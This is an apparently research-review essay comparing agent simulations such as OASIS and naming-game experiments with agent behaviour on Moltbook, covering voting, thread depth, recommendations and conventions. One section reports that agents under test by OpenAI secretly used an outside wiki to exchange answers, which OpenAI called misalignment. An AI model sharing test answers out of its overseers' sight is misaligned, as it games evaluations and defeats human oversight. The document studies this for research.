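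The concentration may be less remarkable than it sounds, because a tenth of the accounts wrote 78% of all posts on the site, so a few would probably dominate any topic. Cha and Kim don't compare the top five authors' share of the claims with their share of the sampled posts, which would show whether those authors favored the subject or just wrote a lot. The claims are also hard to identify. Of 50 posts that Qwen had marked as strong claims, a second model, Claude Sonnet, marked only 19 the same way. Still, the study gives no reason to think that a typical agent on Moltbook identifies with other agents.

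### How much human control is plausible?

People could have typed as many posts as Moltbook received during its launch period. At the end of January, the site received nearly 43,000 posts a day, or about 2.5 per owner. For that period, the totals alone don't support the usual reply to Li, that there were far too many posts for people to have written most of them.

The argument is stronger for the spring. In Cha and Kim's data, the most active tenth of accounts produced most of the site's posts, averaging about 30 posts per account per day in addition to comments. The busiest account averaged one post every 3.4 minutes for 15 days. A few owners might write 30 posts a day by hand, but it is very unlikely that hundreds did so for two weeks.

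Some accounts were also clearly automated at launch. Lewis examined the agent eudaemon_0, which wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days, almost half of them within five seconds of the previous one. It once published two comments of more than 700 characters less than a millisecond apart. Lewis selected agents that looked automated, so we can't infer from these cases how common such accounts were. Lewis argues that regular posting can prove an account is automated, but that irregular posting is only weak evidence of a person.

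Zhang and colleagues found that activity on Moltbook peaked during business hours in North America and Europe. They infer that owners ran most agents interactively. But an agent on a laptop would show the same pattern if its owner closed the laptop at night.

High volume makes it unlikely that people typed the posts, but owners may still control them in other ways. One instruction from an owner can lead to hundreds of posts. Owners can also write an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules into its files and then leave it alone. *When Agents Talk* (2026) therefore describes Moltbook's agents as closer to programmable personas than to independent actors, although some owners give their agents much more freedom than others.

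OpenClaw's standard files also influence agents whose owners write nothing. By July 2026, the default personality file began, "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Lewis thinks such text is a likelier source of the agents' reflective tone than the online philosophy in their training data, which tends to be argumentative. If so, an agent could write about its identity unprompted by its owner, but the default text would still be the cause. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) treats its findings as patterns on the site rather than clean evidence about autonomous agents. This is also the safest way to read the studies of religion and governance.

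Li's objection therefore gives good reason to doubt that agents spontaneously founded institutions, but little reason to doubt that they wrote most of the posts. Agents probably wrote much of the text about governance, religion and identity, though the ideas may have come from their owners, from OpenClaw or from Moltbook's instructions.

Governance counts as untested because Project Sid measured whether agents obey rules, while the Moltbook studies measured only whether agents talk about them. Division of labor is also untested. Owners give their agents different jobs, so finding programmers and poets on Moltbook wouldn't show that agents specialize on their own. Claims about agents as a group are untested too, because the few accounts that make them may be following instructions.

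### From planted priests to borrowed words

Whether agents would found a religion on their own is also untested. Altera introduced Pastafarianism, and a person may well have prompted the post that founded Crustafarianism. If so, agents in both places were spreading a religion that someone had given them. Pastafarianism kept reaching new agents, while Crustafarianism fell from 0.51% of posts before the outage to 0.18% after it. But Altera's priests were instructed to preach, and nobody knows how many agents on Moltbook had similar instructions.

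Lewis found a better counterpart to the planted priests in AI-Noon, an agent that worked for a Muslim household in Singapore. Its instructions included Sufi teachings and prayer reminders. On 29 January, it explained the *isnad*, the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars use to judge whether a saying of the Prophet Muhammad is authentic. Soon eudaemon_0 applied the idea to security, arguing that agents should know who wrote and checked a skill before trusting it. By 8 February, other agents had used the word in 4,618 posts and comments.

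The word is so rare that thousands of agents probably didn't start using it independently. Some of the 4,618 items may be copies of the same text, but agents clearly picked up the term from other agents or from owners who had seen it on Moltbook. An agent can borrow a word and still write about the same things as before, so this is consistent with the finding that agents' posts hardly change under each other's influence.

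On Moltbook, as in Project Sid, a religious idea that someone had given to one agent spread to many others. This counts as partly foreseen, since anyone familiar with memes on Reddit could also have predicted it. The idea, *isnad*, concerns chains of transmission, and it changed as it spread. Of the posts and comments by other agents, 1,431 named eudaemon_0 and only 34 named AI-Noon, so the agents mostly lost the record of how the idea had reached them. It would be useful to check next whether agents that write about *isnad* are more careful about which skills they install.

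## Herding, polarization and thread depth in OASIS and on Moltbook

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2024) describes working models of X and Reddit that can hold up to a million agents. It gives specific results on votes and replies, which are easier to count than religious beliefs. The researchers built the simulator to study human social media cheaply, and judged it mainly by how well it reproduced known human behavior. But where the agents behaved differently from people, the researchers drew conclusions about agents, for example that agents follow a crowd more readily. We can check some of those conclusions on Moltbook.

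### How OASIS works

Every agent had a profile. For some experiments, the researchers took descriptions, follow relationships and past posts from real X accounts. For others, they drew an age, a personality type and a profession at random and had a language model write a matching character. The agents mostly ran on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta.

Time passes in three-minute steps. Each agent has 24 probabilities, one for each hour of the day, which set how likely it is to wake in a given step. An agent that wakes gets a few posts and a menu of actions. The full menu has 21 actions, including posting, commenting, reposting, liking, disliking, following, muting and searching, but each experiment used only some of them. The agent gives a reason for its choice, and the scaffold stores both in the agent's memory. One option is to do nothing, which the prompt describes as what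 the agent will want to do most of the time.

A recommendation system decides which posts an agent sees. On the simulated X, agents get popular posts from accounts they follow, plus posts by strangers with a high score on this formula:

score = recency × followers × similarity

Recency starts at 1 for a new post and falls to 0 as the post ages. The follower factor is the base-1,000 logarithm of the author's follower count, with a minimum of 1, so an author with a million followers gets twice the score of one with a thousand. Similarity is the cosine between the post's embedding and the embedding of the agent's profile and recent posts.

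The simulated Reddit uses a "hot score" that Reddit once disclosed:

hot score = log₁₀(net votes) + *s* × (time of posting ÷ 45,000)

Net votes are the difference between likes and dislikes, ignoring the sign and counting zero as one. Time is in seconds since a fixed date in 2005, and *s* is 1 if likes outnumber dislikes, −1 if dislikes outnumber likes, and 0 if they are equal. Having ten times as many net likes raises a post's score as much as being posted 12.5 hours later. Because *s* can be negative, a new post with one dislike and no likes goes straight to the bottom.

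### Rumors, a dilemma and planted votes

The first experiment replayed 198 posts from two collections of Twitter rumors, each with the 100 to 700 users involved. The agents could only like, repost, follow or do nothing, and the simulation covered the first 150 minutes. Yang and colleagues compared three simulated curves with the real ones: the number of users who reposted, the length of the longest chain of reposts, and the breadth, meaning how many users were at the same distance from the original post. The typical gap was about 30% of the real final value. The number of users and the breadth showed no consistent bias, but the simulated chains were too short.

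This experiment tested whether agents can stand in for people, so its success is weak evidence of how networks of agents behave. The lack of deep threads may be more informative, and its cause is discussed further below.

The second experiment was about *group polarization*, the tendency of like-minded people to take more extreme positions after talking to each other. One agent asked whether Helen, a successful writer of westerns, should risk her time on an ambitious novel. Agents based on 196 real X users with large followings discussed the question for 80 steps. Every ten steps, the researchers asked each agent for its advice, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answer was more extreme than the agent's first one. The agents' advice became increasingly conservative, especially when they ran on a version of their model stripped of its safety training. Those agents used more phrases like "always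 better".

The researchers prompted the agents to start with conservative views, so the experiment shows an assigned opinion getting stronger. It doesn't show a population splitting into opposing camps, which is what most people mean by polarization. Yang and colleagues also describe no control group that answered the questionnaire repeatedly without discussion, so some of the change could come from agents repeating their own earlier answers in stronger words.

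A separate test added 10,000 and then 100,000 ordinary agents to the same 196. The original 196 then gave more varied advice, which GPT-4o-mini rated as more helpful. So the same discussion could make agents more extreme over time, while adding more agents made their answers more varied.

The third experiment tested the *herd effect*, the tendency to follow earlier voters' visible votes or judgments. It copied a 2013 experiment on people, which, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues, found that a single planted upvote made later upvotes 32% more likely. Yang and colleagues took 116,932 real Reddit comments and gave each one a planted like, a planted dislike or neither. Then 3,600 agents voted for 40 steps. After a planted like, comments had final scores similar to those in the human experiment. After a planted dislike, people tended to push the score back up, while agents added dislikes or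 held back likes. Yang and colleagues concluded that humans have "a stronger critical mind".

They also tried this with 21,919 false posts, such as a claim that the Battle of France took place in Seattle. With 100 agents, the first vote made no difference. With 10,000, comments disagreed more with posts that had started with a dislike, and disagreement also rose overall, which the researchers interpreted as a large group correcting itself. But a planted dislike sends a post to the bottom of the feed, so it could have changed which agents saw the post as well as what they thought of it.

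The last experiment had 196 prominent agents and a million ordinary ones, and ran for up to a week on 24 high-end processors. The researchers chose four true news stories, invented a false version of each, and had the same prominent agent post both versions. Over 60 steps, the agents wrote 733,824 posts. For all four stories, more posts resembled the false version than the true one.

This evidence is weaker than the number of agents suggests. An ordinary agent had a 1% chance of being activated in each step, so about 55% of the million never did anything. The experiment used only four pairs of stories, and the researchers matched posts to stories by shared words, giving rare words more weight. A post that debunked the false story would count as related to it, and a false story with more distinctive words could get more matches without having more influence.

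### Agents on Moltbook rarely downvote

The herding result depends on downvotes, and Moltbook has hardly any. De Marzo and colleagues found that 0.31% of 13.5 million votes on posts were downvotes. Comments are even less suitable for testing the result. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments, and 97.3% of the comments had no upvotes. OASIS planted votes on comments when it compared agents with people, so a direct counterpart on Moltbook would have at most 1,084 downvoted comments to study.

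Only 1.3% of Moltbook posts with at least one comment have any downvotes, and based on the totals, these posts average at most about 1.8 downvotes each, so pile-ons are unusual. But herding could also show up as missing upvotes, and nobody knows how many agents saw a post after its first downvote. A downvoted post may also just be worse than others. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to add votes at random, as in the 2013 experiment. Nobody has done this on Moltbook, so herding there is untested for both upvotes and downvotes.

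Nothing in OASIS suggested that downvotes would be scarce on Moltbook, so this counts as a miss. OASIS agents used dislikes enough to pull scores below those that people gave. One reason may be that they saw a dislike option every time they could vote, with an instruction to dislike posts that they disagreed with or found uninteresting. Moltbook's general instructions recommended upvoting good posts, but its heartbeat checklist had no voting step until around 1 March. A step was then added for agents to upvote everything they "genuinely enjoy", and the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8% in the few days that Zerhoudi and colleagues could observe.

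A missing step can explain why agents vote so little, but not why nearly all their votes are positive. A likelier cause is the agreeableness that Park and colleagues saw in Smallville. Agents don't seem to save their downvotes for harmful content. The ten accounts that wrote the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues' classifier, received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Their downvote share of 0.27% is lower than the average for posts and comments in the same data.

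### Large threads get fewer upvotes than expected

On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, it gets about six times as many. De Marzo and colleagues found that

average upvotes ∝ (number of comments)^0.79

and 10^0.79 is about 6.2. With a hundred times as many comments, a post would get 38 times the upvotes instead of 100. Direct replies to the post, by contrast, grow almost in proportion to the total number of comments, as they do on Reddit.

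Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that commenting and upvoting diverged because only commenting was on the checklist, but this can't be the whole explanation. If agents were equally reluctant to upvote on every post, all posts would lose the same fraction of their upvotes, and the exponent would still be 1. The exponent also stayed below 1 long after upvoting was added to the checklist. Some factor must change as threads get larger, and De Marzo and colleagues tested four candidates.

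| Possible explanation | What De Marzo and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Large threads attract more downvotes, so upvotes alone understate the voting | Adding or subtracting downvotes leaves the exponent at 0.79 |
| Agents vote for well-known authors, whatever the size of the thread | The exponent is below 1 for authors with low, middling and high karma or follower counts |
| Upvotes stop early while comments keep coming | After 24 hours, posts have 99.4% of their three-day upvotes and 98.3% of their comments |
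| Large threads are arguments, which attract replies but no approval | The exponent is slightly lower in threads where agents mostly agree |

In the second test, the exponent was 0.91 for authors with the least karma and 0.67 for those with the most, so the difference from Reddit was largest for high-karma authors. De Marzo and colleagues don't have an explanation for this.

In the third test, most posts had only one snapshot per day, which is enough to show that the low exponent doesn't come from taking snapshots too early. But nearly all activity happens within the first day, so daily snapshots can't show whether early visitors vote and comment while later ones only comment. That behavior would produce the same pattern in the final counts.

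Repeat commenting could be a simpler explanation, and the four tests don't cover it. An agent can comment on a post many times but should be able to upvote it only once. If repeat commenters write a larger share of the comments in large threads, upvotes will lag behind comments even if every visitor votes. De Marzo and colleagues removed the worst cases as spam, but their filter keeps threads in which each author wrote up to five comments on average. Zerhoudi and colleagues' data include 58,747 cases of an agent writing five or more comments in somebody else's thread. Researchers could check this explanation by counting upvotes per distinct commenter.

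Whatever the cause, this is one of the better-documented differences between Moltbook and Reddit. OASIS didn't report anything like it, so it counts as something the simulation failed to predict.

### How flat are the threads?

Two studies of Moltbook seem to disagree about whether agents reply to each other's comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 85.6% of threads with comments were flat, meaning that every comment answered the original post. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13.2% of threads with at least 25 comments were flat.

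Most of the difference comes from thread size. A thread with one comment has to be flat, and the median thread in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had only two commenters. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found that 6.6% of 11.25 million comments were replies to other comments. More than half of the comments were in 3,504 huge threads with almost no such replies, so the rate elsewhere could be as high as 14%.

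Suppose that each comment after the first has the same chance, *q*, of answering another comment. A thread with *n* comments is then flat with probability

(1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1)

For a thread with three comments, this probability is 87% if *q* is 6.6% and 74% if *q* is 14%. For a thread with 25 comments, it is 19% and 3%, respectively. Real replies cluster more than the calculation assumes, but the calculation shows that 85.6% and 13.2% can both be true of the same site with the same low reply rate.

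Zerhoudi and colleagues' crawler missed some replies to comments, which adds to the difference. The datasets also cover different periods. Zerhoudi and colleagues' data ends on 9 March, just after the redesigned checklist made replying to activity on one's own posts the first priority. De Marzo and colleagues' data runs to October, and they mention that the distribution of thread depth had one peak at launch but two over the longer period. Perhaps the new instruction produced a second group of deeper threads, though De Marzo and colleagues didn't test this.

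Long threads are rarely flat, but they are shallow. In threads with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies had a median length of three and rarely exceeded seven. A thread with ten times as many comments is only about 1.3 times as deep, but almost 13 times as wide. In a standard model of branching discussions, depth and width would each grow about threefold.

After adjusting for size, deeper threads on Moltbook are narrower, in nearly the same proportion as on Reddit and Twitter. But on Moltbook this happens because threads get wider as they grow, and hardly any deeper. Researchers who looked only at the relationship between depth and width could miss this difference and conclude that agents hold conversations much as people do.

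*Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) offers the clearest comparison with people, matching five Moltbook communities with subreddits on similar topics. On average, 66.3% of the Reddit comments were replies to other comments, compared with 6.4% on Moltbook. The lowest figure for any subreddit was 48.1% and the highest for any Moltbook community was 7.8%, so the choice of topic can't explain the gap.

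### Was the missing depth in OASIS an error?

Discussions are shallow both in OASIS and on Moltbook, with many agents reacting to an original message and few reacting to the reactions. OASIS's creators may therefore have mistaken a real property of agents for a defect. Similarly, Smallville's creators reported their agents' agreeableness as an error before it turned up on Moltbook.

The comparison is looser for depth, which means a chain of reposts in OASIS and a chain of replies on Moltbook. Agents in OASIS could comment only on posts, not on other comments, so even its model of Reddit couldn't have produced a reply thread deeper than one level.

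Yang and colleagues attribute the short repost chains in OASIS to their recommendation system and user profiles. Long chains need ordinary users who pass a post on to people who wouldn't otherwise have seen it, and the researchers had too little data to model such users well. Their recommendation formula also favors authors with many followers. If most agents see a rumor directly from the famous account that started it, they will repost it from that account, and the chain will end after one step.

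One of their tests supports this explanation. When they switched off the recommendation system, most rumors stopped spreading early, after a single prominent account had broadcast them, except among groups of fans who already followed each other. The same model was making the decisions, so the spread depended heavily on which posts the software showed to whom. The short chains therefore can't be put down to the agents alone, though the test doesn't prove that a better recommendation system would produce chains of human length.

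A similar alternative explanation applies to Moltbook. Until March, the checklist sent agents to the feed, which consists of posts, and had no step for reading replies to their own posts. An agent following that list would write top-level comments even if it were willing to continue a conversation. The March redesign is a natural experiment for testing this explanation. In its first four days, the share of threads in which the post's author took part didn't rise (it went from 13.1% to 12.7%), which suggests that agents may be reluctant to continue conversations even when told to. But that is a short period, and the October dataset would allow a much better test.

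For now, the shallow discussion on Moltbook counts as partly foreseen. OASIS showed a lack of depth in a related kind of behavior, but its creators attributed it to the simulator and didn't expect it of agents elsewhere. The two could plausibly share a cause, possibly the software that selects what agents read.

### Recommending submolts to agents

OASIS recommends posts that resemble an agent's profile, on the assumption that the agent will be interested in them. This was bound to be true to some extent in the simulator, because the prompt told agents to act consistently with their self-descriptions. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (Li, Han and Zhang, June 2026) suggests that it is barely true on Moltbook. The study tested nine ways of predicting which submolts an agent would post or comment in for the first time, using nine weeks of data to predict the tenth,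 the last week of March.

Recommending the most popular submolts to everyone, the simplest serious method, was statistically tied for first place. Its top ten suggestions included 2.3% of the new submolts that agents went on to use, compared with 2.4% for a method based on which submolts tend to share agents. Methods designed to learn each agent's tastes did worse, at 1.3 to 1.5%. Matching submolts to the agent's past posts scored 0.6%, and matching them to its profile description scored 0.1%, slightly better than random guessing.

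All these figures are low, partly because the data is sparse. But sparse data doesn't explain why personal tastes helped so little, since the personalized methods did no better than the popular list even for the most active agents. Among agents with at least 100 posts and comments, the main taste-learning method found 0.24%, compared with 0.84% for the method based on shared agents.

Accuracy also stayed flat when the researchers trained the methods on four weeks of data and tested them one to four weeks later. Recommendations for people usually go out of date as their tastes change. The stable accuracy fits Li and colleagues' earlier finding that agents' posts hardly change under the influence of other agents. However, the four-week test could include only the small minority of agents still active by then.

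The test may miss preferences that agents do have, because it excluded every submolt an agent had already used. This exclusion is standard practice, but in Feng and colleagues' data 85.6% of agents took part in only one submolt. A cryptocurrency agent that stays in the cryptocurrency submolt has a strong and lasting preference that this test cannot detect. The result is therefore compatible with the evidence that newcomers choose submolts that suit them, since an agent's interests may help predict its first submolt but not the ones it joins later.

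The study also complicates Zerhoudi and colleagues' description of voting on Moltbook as "votes without signal". When Li, Han and Zhang gave more weight to activity that had earned more karma, the popular list included 5.3% of new submolts instead of 2.3%. Votes therefore contain some information about where agents will go, though this may reflect visibility rather than quality, since many agents see a submolt whose posts get many upvotes.

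These results matter for the OASIS simulations of X because the simulated agents saw posts chosen to suit their interests. In the million-agent run, new follows formed dense clusters, which the researchers took as a sign of distinct communities. We have less reason to expect such clusters, or the echo chambers that could grow out of them, on a site where agents mostly go where the others go.

### Polarization and false news

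To test group polarization on Moltbook, researchers would have to find agents that share a leaning on some question and follow their opinions for weeks as they talk. There seems to be no such study. The closest is *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026), which looks at whether the tone of a post carries over into its replies. Tone is a poor substitute for opinion because two agents can disagree politely, and the paper notes that a neutral reply may be helpful, evasive or bland.

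The indirect evidence is mostly against polarization. Agents seldom disagree with each other and show little sign of influencing each other, both of which would make it harder for discussion to push a group toward extreme views. They also rarely discuss politics. Zerhoudi and colleagues classified only 0.3% of posts and comments as political. An unusually high share of these, 36%, were labeled toxic, but toxicity doesn't show that opinions are moving apart.

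Later simulations don't settle whether to expect polarization either. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) summarizes several in which networks of agents developed echo chambers and human-like polarization. In another, by Cau and colleagues, agents debated over several rounds and moved toward agreement because they were more inclined to accept arguments than to reject them. Those agents had no distinct personalities and no network of contacts, which may explain the difference. Polarization on Moltbook is untested.

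The prediction that false news attracts more posts than true news is also untested on Moltbook. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* studies propaganda, which is not a measure of falsehood, because manipulative posts can be true and false posts can be neutral in tone. A proper test would match true and false claims on the same subject, as OASIS did, and count how many agents repeated each one. Even a positive result would only partly confirm OASIS, because earlier research on Twitter had found that false news spreads further among people.

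De Marzo and colleagues warn that false information could persist on Moltbook indefinitely and reach every agent through its hubs. They argue that a scale-free network has no threshold below which something contagious dies out. This mathematical result describes an idealized network and may not apply to Moltbook. Sodano and colleagues found that the network of commenters isn't strictly scale-free, and nobody has measured how likely an agent is to believe or repeat what it reads.

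There is more evidence on whether agents correct each other, and it doesn't support what OASIS found. In OASIS, large groups disagreed with false posts more than small groups did. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* found almost no public correction in the Moltbook communities it examined, even though the site's instructions encouraged agents to correct wrong posts. Agents also rarely link to outside sources that could settle a question. Of 971,325 links on the site, 1,439 went to the research archive arXiv and 290 to Wikipedia. But the false posts in OASIS were absurd, and agents on Moltbook may seldom see anything so obviously wrong. Posting a few hundred equally absurd claims on Moltbook, with the site's permission, would show whether agents there object.

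## Shared conventions in the laboratory and on a wiki used by agents

A *convention* is one of several equally good ways of doing something that a group settles on, such as driving on the left. The main reason to follow it is that others do, whereas an agent voting on a post can also consider whether the post is good. In autumn 2024, two teams released experiments on whether groups of agents would settle on conventions without a leader. Less than two years later, thousands of agents that no researcher had brought together left notes for each other on a public wiki, and the record shows which habits they shared.

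### The naming game

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had agents play a *naming game*. At each step, the software picked two agents at random, and each chose a name from a list of ten letters without knowing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Groups usually had 24 agents, all running on the same model, and each agent could see the results of its last five turns. The prompt described a game between two players and didn't mention a group, so agents had no reason to seek agreement beyond their current partner.

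With all four models tested, groups ended up using a single letter. Several letters were about equally popular at first, and then one quickly took over. This happened by about the fifteenth round with three of the models and took longer with the oldest, Llama 2. Groups of 200 agents also settled on one letter. So did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet, but they always chose A, which individual agents already preferred.

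The winner could also be predictable when individual agents had no preference. In a version with only two names, Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M in 5,079 of 10,000 first turns, but all 40 groups settled on M. The preference appeared by the third turn and depended on what the agent remembered. An agent that had failed to match with M and then with Q chose M next 85% of the time, while an agent that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing single agents with no history would not have revealed this. The evidence is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since 26 of its 40 groups chose M, which could easily be chance.

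The researchers then tested how hard it is to overturn a convention. They started with groups in which every agent remembered only one name, and made some agents always use the other name. The table shows how many of these committed agents it took to convert the rest.

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
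| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1's agents abandoned Q without any outside pressure. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. The usual summary, that a small committed minority can overturn a convention, fits only some of these cases, since 67% is a majority. The range is too wide to give a usable threshold for another model or convention. Group size is a further complication. When Baronchelli's university, City St George's, announced a follow-up study in 2026, it quoted him as saying that there is no single size at which a group's behavior changes.

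Critics objected that the models might have learned about naming games from their training text, and that repeating a word is trivial for a model. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that this overlooks the collective preferences and the tipping points. The objection matters little for predicting what happens on live networks, because agents on a public website were trained on the same kind of text. The points awarded for matching words are a bigger problem, because few websites reward an agent for using the same word as a stranger.

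The study meets the cutoff for foresight. The researchers first released it in October 2024 as *The Dynamics of Social Conventions in LLM populations*, and its subtitle already listed spontaneous emergence, collective biases and tipping points. The details above come from the version published in 2025.

### Following the majority without a reward

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *Language Understanding as a Constraint on Consensus Size in LLM Societies*, tested agents that gained nothing by agreeing. Each agent held one of two opinions with meaningless names, k and z, and half the group started with each. At every step, the software picked one agent, showed it a list of all the others with their opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory. The software repeatedly swapped the two names at random so that any preference for one letter would cancel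 out.

The prompt labeled the other agents "friends" but included no arguments for either opinion. ScienceAlert points out that the agents received no reward for agreeing and no instruction to cooperate. The experiment shows what agents do when they have almost nothing but the majority's opinion to base a choice on.

The researchers described the result with a formula. Let *m* be the majority's lead, the difference between the two camps divided by the size of the group. It is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone holds the first opinion. The chance that an agent chooses the first opinion is then approximately

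*P*(*m*) = ½ [tanh(*βm*) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number *β*, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. At *β* = 0 they toss a coin. If 80% of a group holds the first opinion, *m* is 0.6, and an agent chooses that opinion 77% of the time at *β* = 1 and 92% of the time at *β* = 2. So at *β* = 2 an 80% majority tends to grow, while at *β* = 1 it tends to shrink. Below 1, any majority tends to disappear.

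In groups of 50, agents running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while those running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku or Llama 3 70B never did. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge and language understanding, generally had a stronger tendency to follow the majority (correlation 0.75). This tendency weakened as groups grew, possibly because a longer list of agents' opinions is harder for a model to process. Each model should therefore have a critical group size above which its agents will practically never all agree.

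The first version of the paper put this size at the point where *β* falls to 1, which was about 50 agents for Llama 3 70B. But a *β* slightly above 1 produces only a lasting majority, not full agreement, so a revision in April 2025 used a stricter condition, *β* > ½ ln *N*, where *N* is the number of agents. A rough calculation explains this condition. Once everyone agrees, each agent still picks the other opinion with a probability of about *e*^(−2*β*), so about *N* × *e*^(−2*β*) agents dissent at any time. That number is below one only if the condition holds. For 50 agents, *β* must be at least 1.96.

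Under the stricter condition, the critical size was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, and above 1,000 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers compared these sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 150 relationships, and concluded that the best models coordinate on a superhuman scale. The comparison is loose because nobody gave people the same task, and a person who could read a list of a thousand opinions might also be able to join the majority. *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, AlphaGalileo's notice about the study's 2026 journal publication, warns that agents can agree completely on a wrong decision.

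### Where to write and what to be called

In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing used an outside wiki to exchange answers. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, OpenAI later called this misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions.

The wiki's record is unusually useful for studying conventions because it preserves both what each agent wrote and what it could have read beforehand. An agent could look at the page it was editing and at a feed of the latest edits across the wiki. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo and colleagues used this record to follow how agents chose where to write, what to call themselves and how to word a message. They analyzed 5,929 edits made under the 1,201 names that agents had used at least once to write on a page about a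 test question. Names don't correspond exactly to agents, since an agent could change its name and several could use the same one.

The agents remembered nothing from one test to the next, and a typical name was active for two hours. A habit that lasted for days must therefore have been passed on through the wiki's pages or come from the model itself.

For their first edit on a question page, 403 of the 1,201 names created a new page and the rest added to an existing one. When agents added to a page they hadn't edited before, 89% of the time they chose one that appeared in the last 100 edits. A page's chance of being chosen was close to its share of those edits. For example, a page with a fifth of them received about a fifth of the choices. The fitted slope was 0.87, where 1 would be exact proportionality.

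Pages with many recent edits had usually attracted many agents already, so the researchers separated the effects of recent edits and past visitors. Among pages with similar numbers of past visitors, those with ten recent edits were about eight times as likely to be chosen as those with one. Among pages with similar numbers of recent edits, a few past visitors roughly doubled a page's chances, but fifty raised them no further. Recent visibility therefore mattered much more than accumulated popularity, unlike in preferential attachment.

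A simple model reproduces how the agents gathered on pages. Each simulated agent creates a new page with probability 0.26 and otherwise picks one of the last 100 edits at random and writes on that page. In the record, 9.7% of pages attracted at least ten names and 0.7% at least forty, compared with 8.4% and 0.5% in the model. Some pages become crowded because each new message puts the page back at the top of the feed, where the next agent is likely to see it. The model's only parameter is the rate of page creation, which the researchers measured rather than adjusted to fit the number of visitors.

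The agents' names were also very alike. The 1,201 names contained 4,128 pieces, such as Open, AI, Agent, Research and Helper, but only 256 different ones. Nolan reports that about half of all accounts on the wiki had names that referred to OpenAI. The chance that a new name contained a common piece was close to that piece's share of the last 30 names. Earlier names had little effect. In a single calculation, the coefficient was 0.83 for the last 30 names and 0.19 for the 30 before them. In a separate calculation, the coefficient was 0.64 for names on the page where the agent first wrote and 0.37 for recent names in the feed.

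The model for names also has one parameter. A simulated newcomer builds a name from three pieces, each with a 93% chance of being copied from the last 30 names and a 7% chance of being new. The model produces 252 different pieces, almost the same as the real number, but this is weak evidence for the model because the researchers chose 7% partly to match that number, and 7% of 3,603 pieces is 252. The model also roughly reproduces how often rare, common and very common pieces appeared, which is better evidence.

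### How to word a message

To study wording, De Marzo and colleagues picked 17 conventions in which two forms competed. For example, agents wrote either R4 or #4 for the fourth round of questions. The researchers compared the form each agent chose when it first used a convention with the share of each form already on the page.

| Type of convention | Number | Example | Slope | Combined floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
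| Terms coined on the wiki | 2 | R4 or #4 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Typographic habits | 8 | CONFIRMED or confirmed | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| Near-synonyms | 7 | "deadline" or "horizon" | 0.79 | 0.23 |

The floors in the last column measure how often agents ignore what they see. If *ρ* is the share of form A on the page, the chance that an agent writes A is

*P*(A) = *μ*_A + (1 − *μ*_A − *μ*_B) *ρ*

One way to read this rule is that an agent writes A out of habit with probability *μ*_A and B out of habit with probability *μ*_B. Otherwise it copies a randomly chosen example from the page, which is A with probability *ρ*. Suppose the two floors are 0.05 and 0.04, and A makes up 80% of the examples. Then

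*P*(A) = 0.05 + 0.91 × 0.80 = 0.778

so the agent writes A about 78% of the time. It would write A 5% of the time on a page with no A at all, and 96% of the time on a page with nothing else. Coined terms have low floors because an agent is unlikely to produce an invented term it hasn't seen. Capital letters and number formats have higher floors because models already have their own ways of writing them.

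The page influenced the agents more than the feed did. In 348 cases, most examples on the page used one form while most of the last 30 uses elsewhere used the other, and the agents followed the page 72% of the time. When the page differed from their own earlier wording, agents gave up that wording 77% of the time for near-synonyms and about half the time for the other conventions.

The researchers simulated the wording by combining this rule with their model of how agents choose pages. They say each of their three models has a single free parameter, but for wording they fitted two floors for each convention, or 34 numbers. The simulation's predictions of how often two messages would use the same form were off by about 7 percentage points for messages on the same page and 6 points for messages on different pages.

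### Copying or shared circumstances

Agents in the same situation can make the same choices without copying each other. Suppose a fifth of active agents have questions about trade. Pages about trade will receive about a fifth of the recent edits, and about a fifth of newcomers will need those pages. Newcomers' choices would then be proportional to the recent edits in the feed, even if every agent went straight to the page for its own question. The researchers' model ignores what pages are about, so its success doesn't rule this out. The record sorts the 679 question pages into 41 groups, so the researchers could test this explanation by comparing only pages within the same group.

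The same problem affects names. The researchers write that the parts of names that became popular differed from the rest only in that somebody had used them first. But one of their examples is OECD, which was also a source of test questions. An agent looking up OECD figures might well choose that name without seeing anyone else's. Agents that run on the same model might also come up with names like ResearchHelper independently.

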